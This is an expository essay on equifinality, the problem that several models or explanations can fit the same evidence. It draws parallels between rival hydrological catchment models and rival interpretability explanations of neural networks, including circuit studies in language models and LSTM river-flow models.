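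In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) made the most thorough philosophical case against the word "validation". Part of their case is that a correct model's predictions will match the observations, but a model whose predictions match isn't necessarily correct. Inferring that it is commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it must be raining because someone who promised to stay home in the rain is at home. Two errors in a model can also cancel each other out, and the modeller may have no way of knowing. When two models fit equally well, the modeller can choose between them only on grounds such as simplicity, elegance or personal preference.

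The logical point is correct, but it applies to every scientific theory, as Oreskes and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot be used to distinguish a well-tested model from a poor one. They allow that observations can confirm a model to some degree, and that more numerous and more varied observations confirm it more strongly. Their criticism of what modellers did is more damaging. Modellers commonly calibrated a model on one part of the data and "verified" it on the rest. The model usually fit the rest poorly, so they adjusted its parameters again until it fit. The second part of the data had then become more calibration data, and the model had not been tested. Oreskes and colleagues call the result "forced empirical adequacy".

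Looking back after three decades, Andréassian (2023) concludes in *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models* that the two camps were partly discussing different things. A model can have predictive power, explanatory power or both, and each needs its own assessment. He credits the ecologist Hal Caswell with observing in 1976 that a model can be validated as a predictor and refuted as a theory at the same time. B is an example if the real catchment works like A, because B predicts every flow correctly until the store overflows, but a single measurement of the soil would refute it as a theory.

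### When right answers are enough

Many people who use river models need only the flow. An office that issues flood warnings three days ahead could use either A or B for years without the difference causing it any problems. Kirchner partly accepts this view, granting that a model that gives right answers for the wrong reasons can still work while conditions stay like those of the calibration period. The ecologist Edward Rykiel went further and defined a valid model as one that performs well enough for its intended use. By that standard, whether B is true would be a separate scientific question, which the office can leave to others.

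This seems right but incomplete, because the office has to know when conditions are no longer familiar, and the flow record may not contain that information. Under steady rain of 5 mm a day, the upper store in B holds 100 mm, so an overflow limit of 110 mm would fit the record as well as one of 150 or 500. Even from a perfect score, the office could not tell that the store was close to overflowing. Longer predictions carry a further risk because, as Oreskes and colleagues describe, an error too small to notice over a few decades of observations can become large over the lifetime of a waste repository. Vít Klemeš had proposed in 1986 that modellers should test for such failures by trying their models on periods and places unlike those used for calibration.

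Keeping several acceptable models would give the office some protection in the meantime. It could run A and B side by side, with the overflow included, and simulate a doubling of the rainfall before such weather arrived. The two models would agree for the first 13 days and then differ by 2.5 mm a day, more than a third of the river's flow at that point. The office still couldn't tell which model was right, but it would see that it needed to measure the soil.

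## When many explanations fit one network

In the two-store example, models A and B matched the river equally well even though they put the water in different places. Explanations of a neural network can also be equifinal. Several circuits may reproduce its outputs, and several algorithms may describe what a single circuit does. An explanation that passes the usual tests and looks sensible may therefore be one of many, and the others may look just as sensible.

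### A search through every explanation

Nobody can list all the possible explanations of a large network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to make a complete list possible. Their main task was XOR, a function that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. More than one algorithm computes XOR, because the intermediate steps can differ.

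| Inputs | Either is 1 | Both are 1 | Only the left is 1 | Only the right is 1 | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if only the first condition holds. Another checks whether only the left input is 1 and whether only the right input is 1, and outputs 1 if either condition holds. Both are always correct, but they describe different steps between input and output.

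Interpretability researchers have two ways of looking for an algorithm that explains a network. Some first find a circuit that gives the right outputs without the rest of the network, then work out what each part of it computes. Others start with an algorithm and look for parts of the network that correspond to its steps. They accept the correspondence if changing a part of the network affects the output in the same way as changing the matching step.

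Méloux and colleagues tried both approaches on XOR. They searched for circuits and found 85 that reproduced the outputs perfectly. Each circuit had about 536 interpretations on average, for a total of some 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation. They also started from algorithms and found 159 perfect mappings onto the network. These mappings included different algorithms, as well as the same algorithm mapped to different parts of the network.

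One part of a network can have several interpretations. Suppose a unit's activity is 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 for the four rows of the table. A researcher who counts anything above 0.3 as "on" will conclude that the unit detects whether at least one input is 1, while a researcher who uses a cut-off of 0.7 will conclude that it detects whether both inputs are 1.

These networks are tiny, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances to expose a wrong explanation. A language model handles far more varied inputs, which might rule out most of the competing explanations, but it also contains far more possible circuits. Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in larger networks and fewer in networks trained on more tasks at once. They also found multiple circuits in a larger network trained on images of handwritten digits.

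Rival explanations weaken the argument from plausibility because they lower the prior probability of each one. Suppose ten explanations pass every test and only one is right, so each starts with a 10% chance of being right. If 80% of right explanations and 10% of wrong ones look right to people, a plausible explanation has a 47% chance of being right. If 60% of wrong ones look right, that chance falls to 13%. The lower figure seems more realistic, since most people would find both of the XOR algorithms above sensible.

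### Questions, candidates and errors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a general way to define the problem. A researcher who wants to explain a network has to choose three things:

- a set of questions that the explanation should answer, each with a weight for its importance;
- a class of allowed explanations, such as all the circuits in the network;
- a measure of the error in each answer.

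Questions can be about ordinary behaviour ("what is the output for this image?") or about interventions ("what would the output be if this unit were always on?"). The expected error of an explanation e is the weighted average of its errors over all the questions:

expected error(e) = Σ w(q) × D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

Here w(q) is the weight of question q, the weights add up to 1, and D is the measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest expected error, apart from differences the researcher decided in advance to ignore.

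The paper illustrates this with a network that has two redundant pathways, and we can adapt the example to X-rays. Suppose a network has to recognise images from Hospital A, which all have a text label and a metal token in the corner. Other images have neither. Unit T turns on when it detects the text, unit M when it detects the token, and the network answers "Hospital A" if either is on. The allowed explanations are the four circuits that contain T, M, both or neither, and a unit outside the circuit stays off. Half the images come from Hospital A, and the error is the share of images on which the circuit and the network disagree. In the table, ordinary behaviour has a weight of 0.5 and each intervention 0.25.

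| Circuit | Error on ordinary images | Error with T forced on | Error with M forced on | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| T only | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| M only | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| T and M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits make no errors on ordinary images. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't break the tie between them, because T alone and M alone are the same size. Nothing about the network supports choosing T just because text seems a more natural clue than a piece of metal. The interventions break the tie. With M forced on, the network answers "Hospital A" for every image, but the circuit without M still answers according to the text and is wrong about half of them.

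A researcher cannot make a task identifiable by asking fewer questions, because removing a question never eliminates an explanation that answered everything correctly. Allowing fewer explanations can leave a single best one, but that explanation may be poor. If the only candidates were "neither" and "T only", "T only" would win even though it leaves out half the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends that researchers state which candidates they considered and how large the remaining error is. If several explanations tie, researchers should report them all, much as GLUE keeps every behavioural parameter set.

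### Too many candidates or too many mechanisms

The behaviour of the network with units T and M is overdetermined, meaning that several mechanisms are each sufficient to produce it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes this from underspecification, where the researcher allows so many explanations that the evidence cannot rule out all but one, even if the network has only one mechanism.

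The made-up pneumonia classifier can illustrate underspecification. It adds six points for the hospital's label and ignores the metal token. Suppose a researcher doesn't know this and, leaving the haze aside, fits an explanation of the form

score = a × label + b × token

If the label and the token always appear together, any a and b that add up to 6 will fit. The explanation could give all six points to the label, three points to each, or ten to the label and minus four to the token.

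The paper's main remedy for underspecification is to restrict the class of explanations, for example by preferring simple ones. Here, a standard rule that prefers the smallest sum of squares would choose a = 3 and b = 3. This answer is unique but false, because the classifier ignores the token. One image with the label and no token would be more useful, since the classifier would add six points where the explanation predicts three. Restricting the class works well when we have independent reason to believe the restriction, but otherwise it may only hide the ambiguity.

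The remedy for overdetermination is to ask richer questions, usually through more targeted interventions. This was easy with T and M because we already knew where the two mechanisms were. In a large network, one mechanism may take over only in certain contexts, and finding interventions that separate the mechanisms is an unsolved problem.

### Circuits in language models

Later experiments show that the problem also occurs outside toy networks, though their results differ on how serious it is. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) examined a common kind of demonstration in which researchers change a network's answer by altering a group of its neurons, the network's individual units. For example, when the company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a language model, the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba".

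Yavuz tested smaller models from three families on similar two-step questions. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set their activity to what it is when the model answers only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This changed the model's preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

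Separate subsets were common when the model was unsure of its answer (13 of 15 cases) and less common when it was confident (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. If a model only slightly prefers "Scar", many small changes could switch its answer to "Simba". A subset of neurons that can switch the answer need not be part of the process that normally produces "Scar". The experiment is therefore good evidence that several subsets can change an answer, but weaker evidence that several mechanisms produce it.

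Different circuits may also be partial views of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model should predict D after a sequence like A B C D … A B C. They kept the task and search method fixed but varied how common the words were. Rare words led to larger circuits with different connections, which could easily look like evidence of a special mechanism for rare words.

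But the connections found for only some words generally helped with other words too. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most word groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with equally common words gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search returns one of many interchangeable sets of connections. Their tests can detect separate mechanisms, as they did in small networks that used different components for two rules.

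*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports less reassuring results for GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom gave the bill to" with the right name, "Anna". Mahale varied seven choices that researchers make when they search for a circuit, such as how to switch off a connection and how to score the result, and took every option from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median overlap between two circuits, measured by IoU, was 4%.

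Mahale then turned each circuit into a standard statement for the technical documentation that EU law requires for high-risk AI systems. Each statement named the part of the network responsible for the behaviour and how widely the circuit was spread. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common (28%) to late ones. The circuits also agreed in function hardly more than chance would predict, so Mahale rejects the idea that they are interchangeable.

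Both results could be right, because the studies varied different things. Makou and colleagues used one search method throughout, whereas Mahale used several methods with different standards for a good circuit. A third of Mahale's circuits contained just ten of the model's 32,491 connections. Some of these may be only fragments of an explanation, in which case their disagreement would be weak evidence of equifinality. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by which layers they included, the disagreement fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. The circuits therefore carry some information about the model. But a regulator given one of these statements could not be confident that another competent analyst would reach the same conclusion.

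A more precise question sometimes has a single answer. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer in the same sentence-completion task. A set counts if replacing its activity with activity from another sentence changes the answer accordingly often enough. They tested GPT-2 small and five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random starting points. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate. In each of the five, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was enough, while GPT-2 small needed three heads. Models that behaved nearly the same way therefore had different circuits, but the question had only one answer within each of the five.

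That answer still depends on the threshold. When He and colleagues required a success rate of 95%, the smallest set in one model went from two heads to three and back to two during the second half of training, while the model's accuracy stayed about the same.

They also worked out when a limited number of experiments can settle a claim about a network. The experiments must be able to distinguish the network from every possible network for which the claim is false. Let D* be the information per trial that separates the network from the closest of these. To keep the probability of a false claim below α, a researcher needs at least ln(1/α)/D* trials on average. If α is 0.05 and D* is 0.01, that is about 300 trials. If D* is 0, no number of trials is enough, as when a hydrologist tries to choose between models A and B from their flow. In language models with up to 7.6 billion weights, He and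 colleagues used interventions to certify 220 of 223 claims about circuits. Non-identifiability therefore depends on the question and the experiments, and doesn't make every claim about a large network untestable.

### Methods that disagree

Most people who use explanations encounter this problem when two methods explain the same prediction differently. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 84% of practitioners said this happened in their day-to-day work. In 86% of responses to an online study from the same research, practitioners resolved the conflict by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite both figures in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*.

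Some of these conflicts disappear once we know what each method measures. Take an image from Hospital A and the network with units T and M. A method that removes one clue at a time gives the text and the token a score of 0 each, because the network still recognises the hospital from the other clue. A method that adds one clue at a time to a blank image gives each a score of 1, because either is enough. Shapley values, which average a clue's contribution over every possible order of adding the clues, give each a score of 0.5. All three sets of scores are accurate, but a user who sees only the scores might think at least two of the methods are broken.

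*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more about them. This might produce networks that are easier to explain, but agreement alone would be weak evidence of that. Guided backpropagation and an edge detector produce similar pictures, even though the edge detector doesn't use the network at all.

### Two gaps

The comparison with hydrology is inexact because hydrologists compare a river model directly with nature, while an explanation describes a network that is itself a model fitted to the world. A plausible explanation can therefore fail because the network models the world badly or because the explanation describes the network inaccurately.

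People who judge an explanation by its plausibility usually compare it with the world rather than with the network. An explanation can therefore seem right because its error cancels the network's error. The made-up classifier is wrong about pneumonia, and the statement "The haze added six points" is wrong about the classifier, but the statement agrees with medical knowledge.

Researchers have a great advantage over hydrologists, because they can record every number inside a network, repeat a run exactly and alter any part. With such access to a catchment, a hydrologist could choose between models A and B by looking once at the upper store. He and colleagues built a comparable pair of small, noisy networks, one with loops and the other a simple chain. For every input, the two networks' outputs after a fixed delay follow exactly the same probabilities, so no amount of data on those inputs and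 outputs can distinguish them. But an observer who records one internal unit can expect odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

Full access to a network still leaves some ambiguity about how to explain it. Much of the equifinality that Beven describes comes from missing or inaccurate measurements, and a researcher with a copy of a network has neither problem. But an explanation has to leave something out, and many simplifications may be equally accurate. Méloux and colleagues could read every weight in their networks and still found thousands of explanations. People who can only send questions to a company's model and read the answers have less information, which puts them much closer to the hydrologist's position.

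Climate science offers an example of how to use access to a model's parts. O'Loughlin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of understanding. Instrumental understanding is knowing how well a model performs. Statistical understanding is knowing how its outputs relate to its inputs, which is what feature attributions provide. Component-level understanding is being able to identify the part of the model that causes a success or an error. They warn that a feature attribution can be plausible without being faithful.

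In O'Loughlin and colleagues' best example, a set of atmospheric models from the 1990s implied that the ocean carried heat northwards in part of the Southern Hemisphere, when it should have carried it towards the pole. Gleckler and others suspected the simulated clouds, which were known to be unreliable. When they replaced the models' figures for the effect of clouds on radiation with observations, the implied heat flow turned towards the pole. This is much better evidence that the clouds were at fault than a plausible story would be, because the replacement could easily have left the error in place. It is not conclusive, since correcting one part of a model can also compensate for a fault in another. O'Loughlin and colleagues acknowledge that the parts of a climate model interact so much that their effects don't simply add up.

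The method is harder to apply to neural networks. Scientists wrote the cloud component to represent clouds, but nobody assigned a role to any neuron. Williams and colleagues note that neurons and attention heads often have no clear function of their own. O'Loughlin and colleagues therefore recommend building networks in which some parts have a purpose known in advance. One network they describe has layers that enforce physical conservation laws. It was less accurate than an unconstrained network in a simulation of a familiar climate, but more accurate when the climate was 4 °C warmer. The role of these layers is known, but the rest of the network is still just as hard to explain.

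### One true algorithm or several useful accounts

Realists about interpretability hold that a network implements a particular algorithm and that researchers should try to find it. They are not refuted when many explanations pass the same tests. Three circuits matched the ordinary outputs of the network with units T and M, but a realist can fairly say that only the circuit with both units was right and the others were incomplete. For XOR, a realist could argue that the tests were too lenient. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* leaves room for this view but points out that realists need identifiability, because nobody can claim to have found the algorithm if the evidence fits several.

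Pragmatists judge an explanation by what people can do with it. Williams and colleagues, for example, say a key virtue of mechanistic explanations is that they show how to change or control a system. On this view, a network can have two good explanations without any problem, just as a region can have both a road map and a geological map. Méloux and colleagues accept that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the available ones allow prediction and control, but they say that anyone who thinks understanding requires uniqueness will need stricter criteria.

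The pragmatic view is convincing as long as the competing explanations lead to the same action. Someone who wants to predict which images the network will assign to Hospital A can use either T or M. But either of these smaller circuits would mislead an engineer who wants to stop the network from recognising the hospital, because each implies that switching off one unit is enough, when the other unit would take over. Muhumuza and Kalenzi suspected something similar when they switched off a head that responded to text on X-rays and most diagnoses stayed the same. The engineer has to test the repair itself, however sensible the explanation looks.

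## Neural networks that predict river flow

Many hydrologists now predict river flow with neural networks. They have an advantage over most interpretability researchers in explaining these networks because they have independent estimates of snow and soil moisture. If a quantity inside a network trained only on flow appears to rise and fall with the snow, they can check how closely it matches the snow estimates.

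### Memory cells that track snow

The usual choice is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence of daily weather and updates a set of numbers called memory cells. Leaving out some detail, each cell follows the rule

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + aₜ

Here cₜ is the cell's value on day t, fₜ is the share of the previous day's value that it keeps, and aₜ is the amount it adds. If f were always 0.95 and a were the day's rain, the cell would be a store that releases a twentieth of its contents each day, like the slow stores in models A and B. In a trained LSTM, f and a change daily with the weather and the network's own activity. An LSTM can therefore imitate a store of snow or groundwater, but its training doesn't require it to, because it is scored only on flow.

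Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, looked for such stores in two small LSTMs with ten memory cells each. They trained one on a catchment where 56% of the precipitation fell in freezing weather and the other on a catchment without snow. Each network predicted a day's flow from 365 days of weather. On years outside the training data, the NSE was 0.76 for the snowy catchment and 0.72 for the other.

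They first used integrated gradients to estimate how many days of past weather affected a prediction. In the snowy catchment, the number was less than 10 to 20 days in late summer. It grew through the winter and reached 140 to 150 days during the spring melt, which goes back roughly to the start of the snow season. A hydrologist would expect this, since snow that falls in November may not reach the river until April.

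Kratzert and colleagues then compared the memory cells with the snow and soil stores of an established conventional model, because their dataset had no measurements of either. Several cells had correlations above 0.5 with these stores. The cell that matched the snow best, which they called a "snow-cell", went up with precipitation and down with sunshine, and the weather affected it only when the temperature was around or below freezing.

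This was persuasive because the network had received no data on snow, and several separate findings supported the same interpretation. It also answered a common complaint among hydrologists, that a network might predict well without representing anything they would recognise. Kratzert and colleagues thought the match justified using LSTMs in environmental science, and hoped it would help people anticipate how a network would behave in new situations.

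The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because many things besides snow follow the seasons. Two yearly sine waves whose peaks are d days apart have a correlation of cos(2πd/365), which is 0.87 for 30 days and 0.51 for 60. A cell that only followed the temperature, with a delay, might therefore correlate well with the snow store. The response to freezing weather is better evidence, because such a cell would not be expected to respond to precipitation only in the cold. But Kratzert and colleagues showed this for only one sample from one cell, which they had picked for its high correlation. They also could not explain why cells matched the deep soil store more closely in the catchment where groundwater supplied less of the flow (44%, compared with 66% in the snowy catchment).

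In 2022, Lees and others ran a larger test, training a probe to read soil moisture from the memory cells of an LSTM for British rivers. *To bucket or not to bucket* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the probe's estimates had a median correlation of 0.90 with ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past conditions on a 9 km grid. ERA5-Land is itself partly a simulation, so the estimates were compared with another model's soil moisture rather than with measurements in the ground.

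### A nonsense model with good scores

A probe has to be trained on soil moisture data. Some hydrologists avoid the need for such data by building hybrid models, which have named stores from the start. In the hybrid that Acuña Espinoza and colleagues tested, an LSTM uses weather data to set the eight parameters of a conventional model each day, within fixed limits. The conventional model has stores for snow, soil and three kinds of flow, and calculates how much water reaches the river. Training adjusts only the LSTM, and only to improve the predicted flow. If this works as intended, the hybrid is as accurate as an LSTM alone, and anyone can read its soil moisture directly.

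On 669 British catchments, the median NSE was 0.87 for an LSTM alone, 0.84 for the hybrid and 0.76 for the conventional model with fixed parameters. To find out how much the conventional structure contributed, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues tried two others in its place. One was a single bucket with two parameters. The other was deliberately nonsensical, with all the water entering the groundwater store first, then passing through an intermediate store to the soil, and from there into the river.

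They also compared the models on 60 of the catchments, which were large enough for daily data and had little human disturbance. This comparison was fairer because reservoirs and withdrawals put conventional models at a disadvantage. The table gives median scores, and its last column gives the correlation between each model's soil moisture and ERA5-Land's. For the LSTM on its own, that correlation comes from the probe.

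| Structure | NSE with fixed parameters | NSE with an LSTM, 669 catchments | NSE with an LSTM, 60 catchments | Soil moisture correlation with an LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LSTM alone) | – | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Conventional | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Nonsense | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

With an LSTM setting its parameters, the nonsense structure outperformed the conventional model with fixed parameters in 60% of the 669 catchments. It might have done even better with wider parameter limits, because training pushed some parameters to their lower limits, which shortened the delays in the first two stores.

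The structure matters so little because the bucket's daily flow is its contents divided by k, and the LSTM could set k anywhere from 1 to 500 days. If the bucket holds 100 mm, the day's flow can be anything from 0.2 to 100 mm. Suppose the river runs at 4, 2 and 12 mm on three days, with 20 mm of rain before the third. Ignoring evaporation, the bucket holds 100, 96 and 114 mm, so setting k to 25, 48 and 9.5 reproduces the flow exactly. With k fixed at 25, the bucket would release 4.0, 3.8 and 4.5 mm and miss the flood. The structure does limit the total flow over time, because water can't leave the bucket without first entering it, but on most days the LSTM can, in effect, predict the flow itself and set k to produce it.

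The last column matters most for interpreting these models. The nonsense structure's soil moisture matched ERA5-Land almost as well as the conventional structure's. A hydrologist who accepted any structure with a correlation above 0.8 would have accepted all three, so this test would have given no evidence for the conventional structure over the other two. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues explain that soil moisture depends strongly on rain and evaporation, which every model receives as input. The conventional model with fixed parameters also had a correlation of 0.86. Adding the LSTM made its flow predictions much more accurate but didn't bring its soil moisture any closer to ERA5-Land.

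A match between a model's internal quantity and a familiar process is therefore weak evidence that the model works as its diagram shows, at least when an absurd structure can match nearly as well. The snow-cell's match with the snow store may also be weak evidence, because an LSTM with random weights also receives the temperature and keeps a fading memory of it, so some of its cells would probably correlate with the snow store too. Comparing the trained network with random ones would show how much of the match comes from training.

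The correlation is still good evidence that some quantity in the nonsense hybrid follows soil moisture, and a farmer could use that quantity as a rough estimate of soil moisture. But the correlation doesn't support the idea that rain reaches the soil from below.

### How training undid the imposed structure

Two years later, much the same team investigated what the LSTM had done to each structure. Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, start from the idea that a perfect catchment model needs no daily adjustment. If the LSTM keeps changing the parameters, it is probably compensating for something wrong in the model or in the data. They measure the amount of change by its entropy, which for a quantity x with probability density p(x) is

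H = −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx

Entropy is higher when values are more spread out. A parameter that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 has an entropy of ln 1, or 0. If it stays within a tenth of that range, the entropy is ln 0.1, or about −2.3. The entropy falls towards minus infinity as the parameter approaches a constant.

They tested the idea on artificial rivers whose flow came from a known model with three parameters. When they gave the LSTM the true model, it kept the parameters almost constant and recovered the right values. When they gave it the wrong models, the parameters rose and fell with the flow. The predicted flow was practically perfect in every case, so the true model could be identified by the movement of the parameters but not by the NSE.

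Entropies are hard to compare between models with different numbers of parameters. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues therefore measured the entropy of the LSTM's hidden states, the numbers from which it calculates the parameters, and used an LSTM without a catchment model as the reference. A helpful structure should do part of the LSTM's work and so lower the entropy below the reference, while a misleading one should raise it, and the results for the artificial rivers matched these expectations.

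On 671 real British catchments, the median entropy was −151.2 for the LSTM alone, −128.2 for the nonsense hybrid, −113.1 for the conventional hybrid and −111.0 for the bucket. The LSTM alone had the lowest entropy in 91% of catchments, and the conventional hybrid had the lowest in only eight catchments. The added physics therefore seems to have made the task harder for most of these rivers.

These differences are moderate. Each network had 64 hidden states, so the gap of 38 between the conventional hybrid and the LSTM alone is about what we would see if every state varied over a range 1.8 times as wide. Part of the gap could have other causes, such as the number of outputs each network has to produce. The models also differed in accuracy on the real rivers, unlike in the artificial tests, and Álvarez Chaves and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the comparison.

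Their close look at one catchment is more convincing, because it shows how the nonsense structure came to work. The LSTM adjusted the groundwater store's parameter so that the store's contents stayed nearly constant, and water passed through without the usual delay. It also kept the soil's capacity close to the soil's current contents. Any water above the capacity runs off immediately, so new water went almost straight through the soil as well. The hybrid then behaved roughly like a single store with a short delay, which is a reasonable model of a small catchment. The nonsense hybrid therefore had low entropy because its structure was easy to convert into a better one, not because the LSTM had followed that structure.

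The conventional hybrid had changed too. In the same catchment, it did not use its groundwater store and sent most of the water through the stores for faster flow. Its predicted flow looked much like that of the conventional model with fixed parameters, which was already accurate there, so nobody would have noticed the change from the flow alone. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues warn that a correlation with outside data should not be the only test of a hybrid, because the structure that gave a store its name may no longer apply, and the model may not treat the water in a store labelled "groundwater" as groundwater.

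The same doubt applies to parameter changes that look sensible. In one catchment, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues found that the groundwater parameter followed the seasons, making the model release water more slowly in dry periods, and they noted that dry soil does conduct water less well. But Poudel and Steinschneider (2026) point out in *An argument for parsimony in differentiable hydrologic models* that an LSTM may also produce seasonal changes by drifting among equally good parameter sets (equifinality), without representing any change in the catchment. In their hybrids for 531 American catchments, the parameters seldom varied much over time. When they averaged 16 copies of the catchment model, a simpler network that gave each copy one fixed set of parameters did about as well as an LSTM.

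### Responses to one day's weather

Another way to study an LSTM is to change its input and see how its predicted flow changes. An impulse response is the effect of a brief change in one input on the flow over the following days. The simplest way to get one from a model is to run it twice, with the weather altered on a single day in the second run, and subtract the first run's flow from the second's. *Capabilities of Deep Learning Models on Learning Physical Relationships* (2021) describes a similar early experiment, in which researchers gave a trained LSTM invented temperatures and no precipitation.

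 In a second experiment, they added precipitation during the months when snow builds up, to see how it changed the flow during the melt.

Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026), in *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, extracted impulse responses from an LSTM for 672 North American catchments where it predicted flow well. They varied precipitation, temperature and potential evapotranspiration (the water that would evaporate or pass through plants if the supply were unlimited). The responses could differ with the time of year and the size of the change.

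In over 70% of the catchments fed mainly by rain, a short rise in temperature increased the simulated flow even when no rain fell. A warm, dry day should leave the flow of such a river about the same or slightly lower. In catchments fed mainly by snow, higher potential evapotranspiration often raised the LSTM's simulated flow, as if it produced meltwater. Evaporation removes water, but sunny spring days increase evaporation and also melt snow. A network can therefore use potential evapotranspiration to predict melt, much as a network that detects pneumonia can rely on a hospital's label.

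Bayati and colleagues suggest several causes of these errors. Inputs with no direct connection may vary together with the seasons, the training data mix very different kinds of catchment, and the inputs leave out some causes of flow. Training may also favour simple shortcuts. One objection is that warming one day while holding everything else fixed creates weather that is rare in the training data, so the network's response may reveal little about how it handles ordinary days. But the same pattern appears in most rain-fed catchments, so it is probably not an accident, and anyone who used such a network to study a warmer climate would need to know about it.

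Bayati and colleagues judge the responses by whether hydrologists could defend them as real mechanisms, so their test still depends partly on plausibility. Kirchner (2026), in *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints*, proposes using statistical methods to extract impulse responses from the measured flow as well, and comparing them with the model's. The responses can depend on how hard it rains and how wet the ground already is. If a real river responds to a storm within a day when the ground is wet and within three days when it is dry, the model should do the same. A surprising response would then count against a model only if it differed from the river's.

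This is clearly better than judging by expectation, and it works for conventional models as well as networks. But inputs seldom change one at a time in nature, so the statistics have to separate the effect of rain from those of temperature and season, and a mistake there could make a false response look real. Matching responses also can't show which store holds the water. Models A and B, for example, would either both pass or both fail, because they have the same impulse response to rain.

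### Importance scores that depend on the setup

A related problem is that feature attributions for flood models can depend on the researchers' choices. In *What machine learning can and cannot tell us about floods*, a post on the European Geosciences Union's blog, Emma Ford describes a 2026 study of winter floods in near-natural British catchments. She and her colleagues used random forests, which average many decision trees and are not neural networks, and scored each input with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. The most important inputs could change when Ford altered the model's setup, added inputs, changed the spatial scale or used another attribution method.

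Ford and her colleagues added the inputs in groups (location, weather patterns, catchment characteristics and precipitation) and watched how the accuracy and the importance scores changed. If location seems very important at first but loses most of its score once the model receives precipitation data, it was probably standing in for precipitation, since some regions are wetter than others. A single ranking from the full model would not reveal this. Ford concludes that importance scores describe how a particular model uses its data, and do not rank the real causes of floods.

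Chen, Mudd and Moulds (2025), in *Equifinality in River Discharge Prediction Revealed Through Explainable AI*, trained LSTMs on British catchments and found that equally accurate ones relied on different combinations of related inputs. A hydrologist who explained only one of these networks might conclude that soil type controls the river, while a colleague who explained another might conclude that land cover does, and both could be right about their own network.

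A network may not use an input with a physical name as a physical description. Poudel and Steinschneider's hybrids normally receive 30 facts about each catchment, including its climate, geology and soils. When they replaced these with physically meaningless values, the hybrids predicted flow in other years in the same catchments about as well as before. The networks may therefore have used the facts mainly to identify each catchment. In catchments outside the training data, latitude and longitude alone worked about as well as all 30 facts, perhaps because neighbouring catchments tend to behave alike. A high score for "clay content" in such a model could mean only that clay content helps to identify the catchment.

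### What these models do well

Even so, the hybrid with the conventional structure recovered soil moisture without being trained on it, and its soil store had a median correlation of 0.96 with the same store in the stand-alone conventional model. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues take this as evidence that an LSTM can operate a well-tested structure consistently. That seems fair for the soil store, but the unused groundwater store shows that it needn't hold for every part of the model. Decades of use and testing also support the conventional structure, but not the nonsense one.

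LSTMs also have an advantage in catchments with poor data. In the British test, the NSE was below zero in 44 catchments for the conventional hybrid but in only three for the LSTM alone. Most of the 44 were also among the worst for the conventional model, which suggests faulty inputs. If rain gauges miss a fifth of the rain, a model that conserves water cannot produce enough flow. An LSTM can learn to correct the shortfall and predict flow better because its internal quantities need not add up like real water.

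For years, LSTMs were also clearly more accurate than conventional models, but that lead has nearly disappeared. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (Xia, 2026) presents a model built from physical principles, with 35 parameters per catchment and no neural network. AI agents helped build and test successive refinements. The table compares the model's median NSE with those of two kinds of LSTM given the same inputs.

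| Catchments | Xia's model | First LSTM | Second LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 602 in Britain | 0.863 | 0.869 | 0.862 |
| 593 in the United States | 0.765 | 0.751 | 0.754 |
| 505 in Australia | 0.778 | 0.762 | 0.753 |

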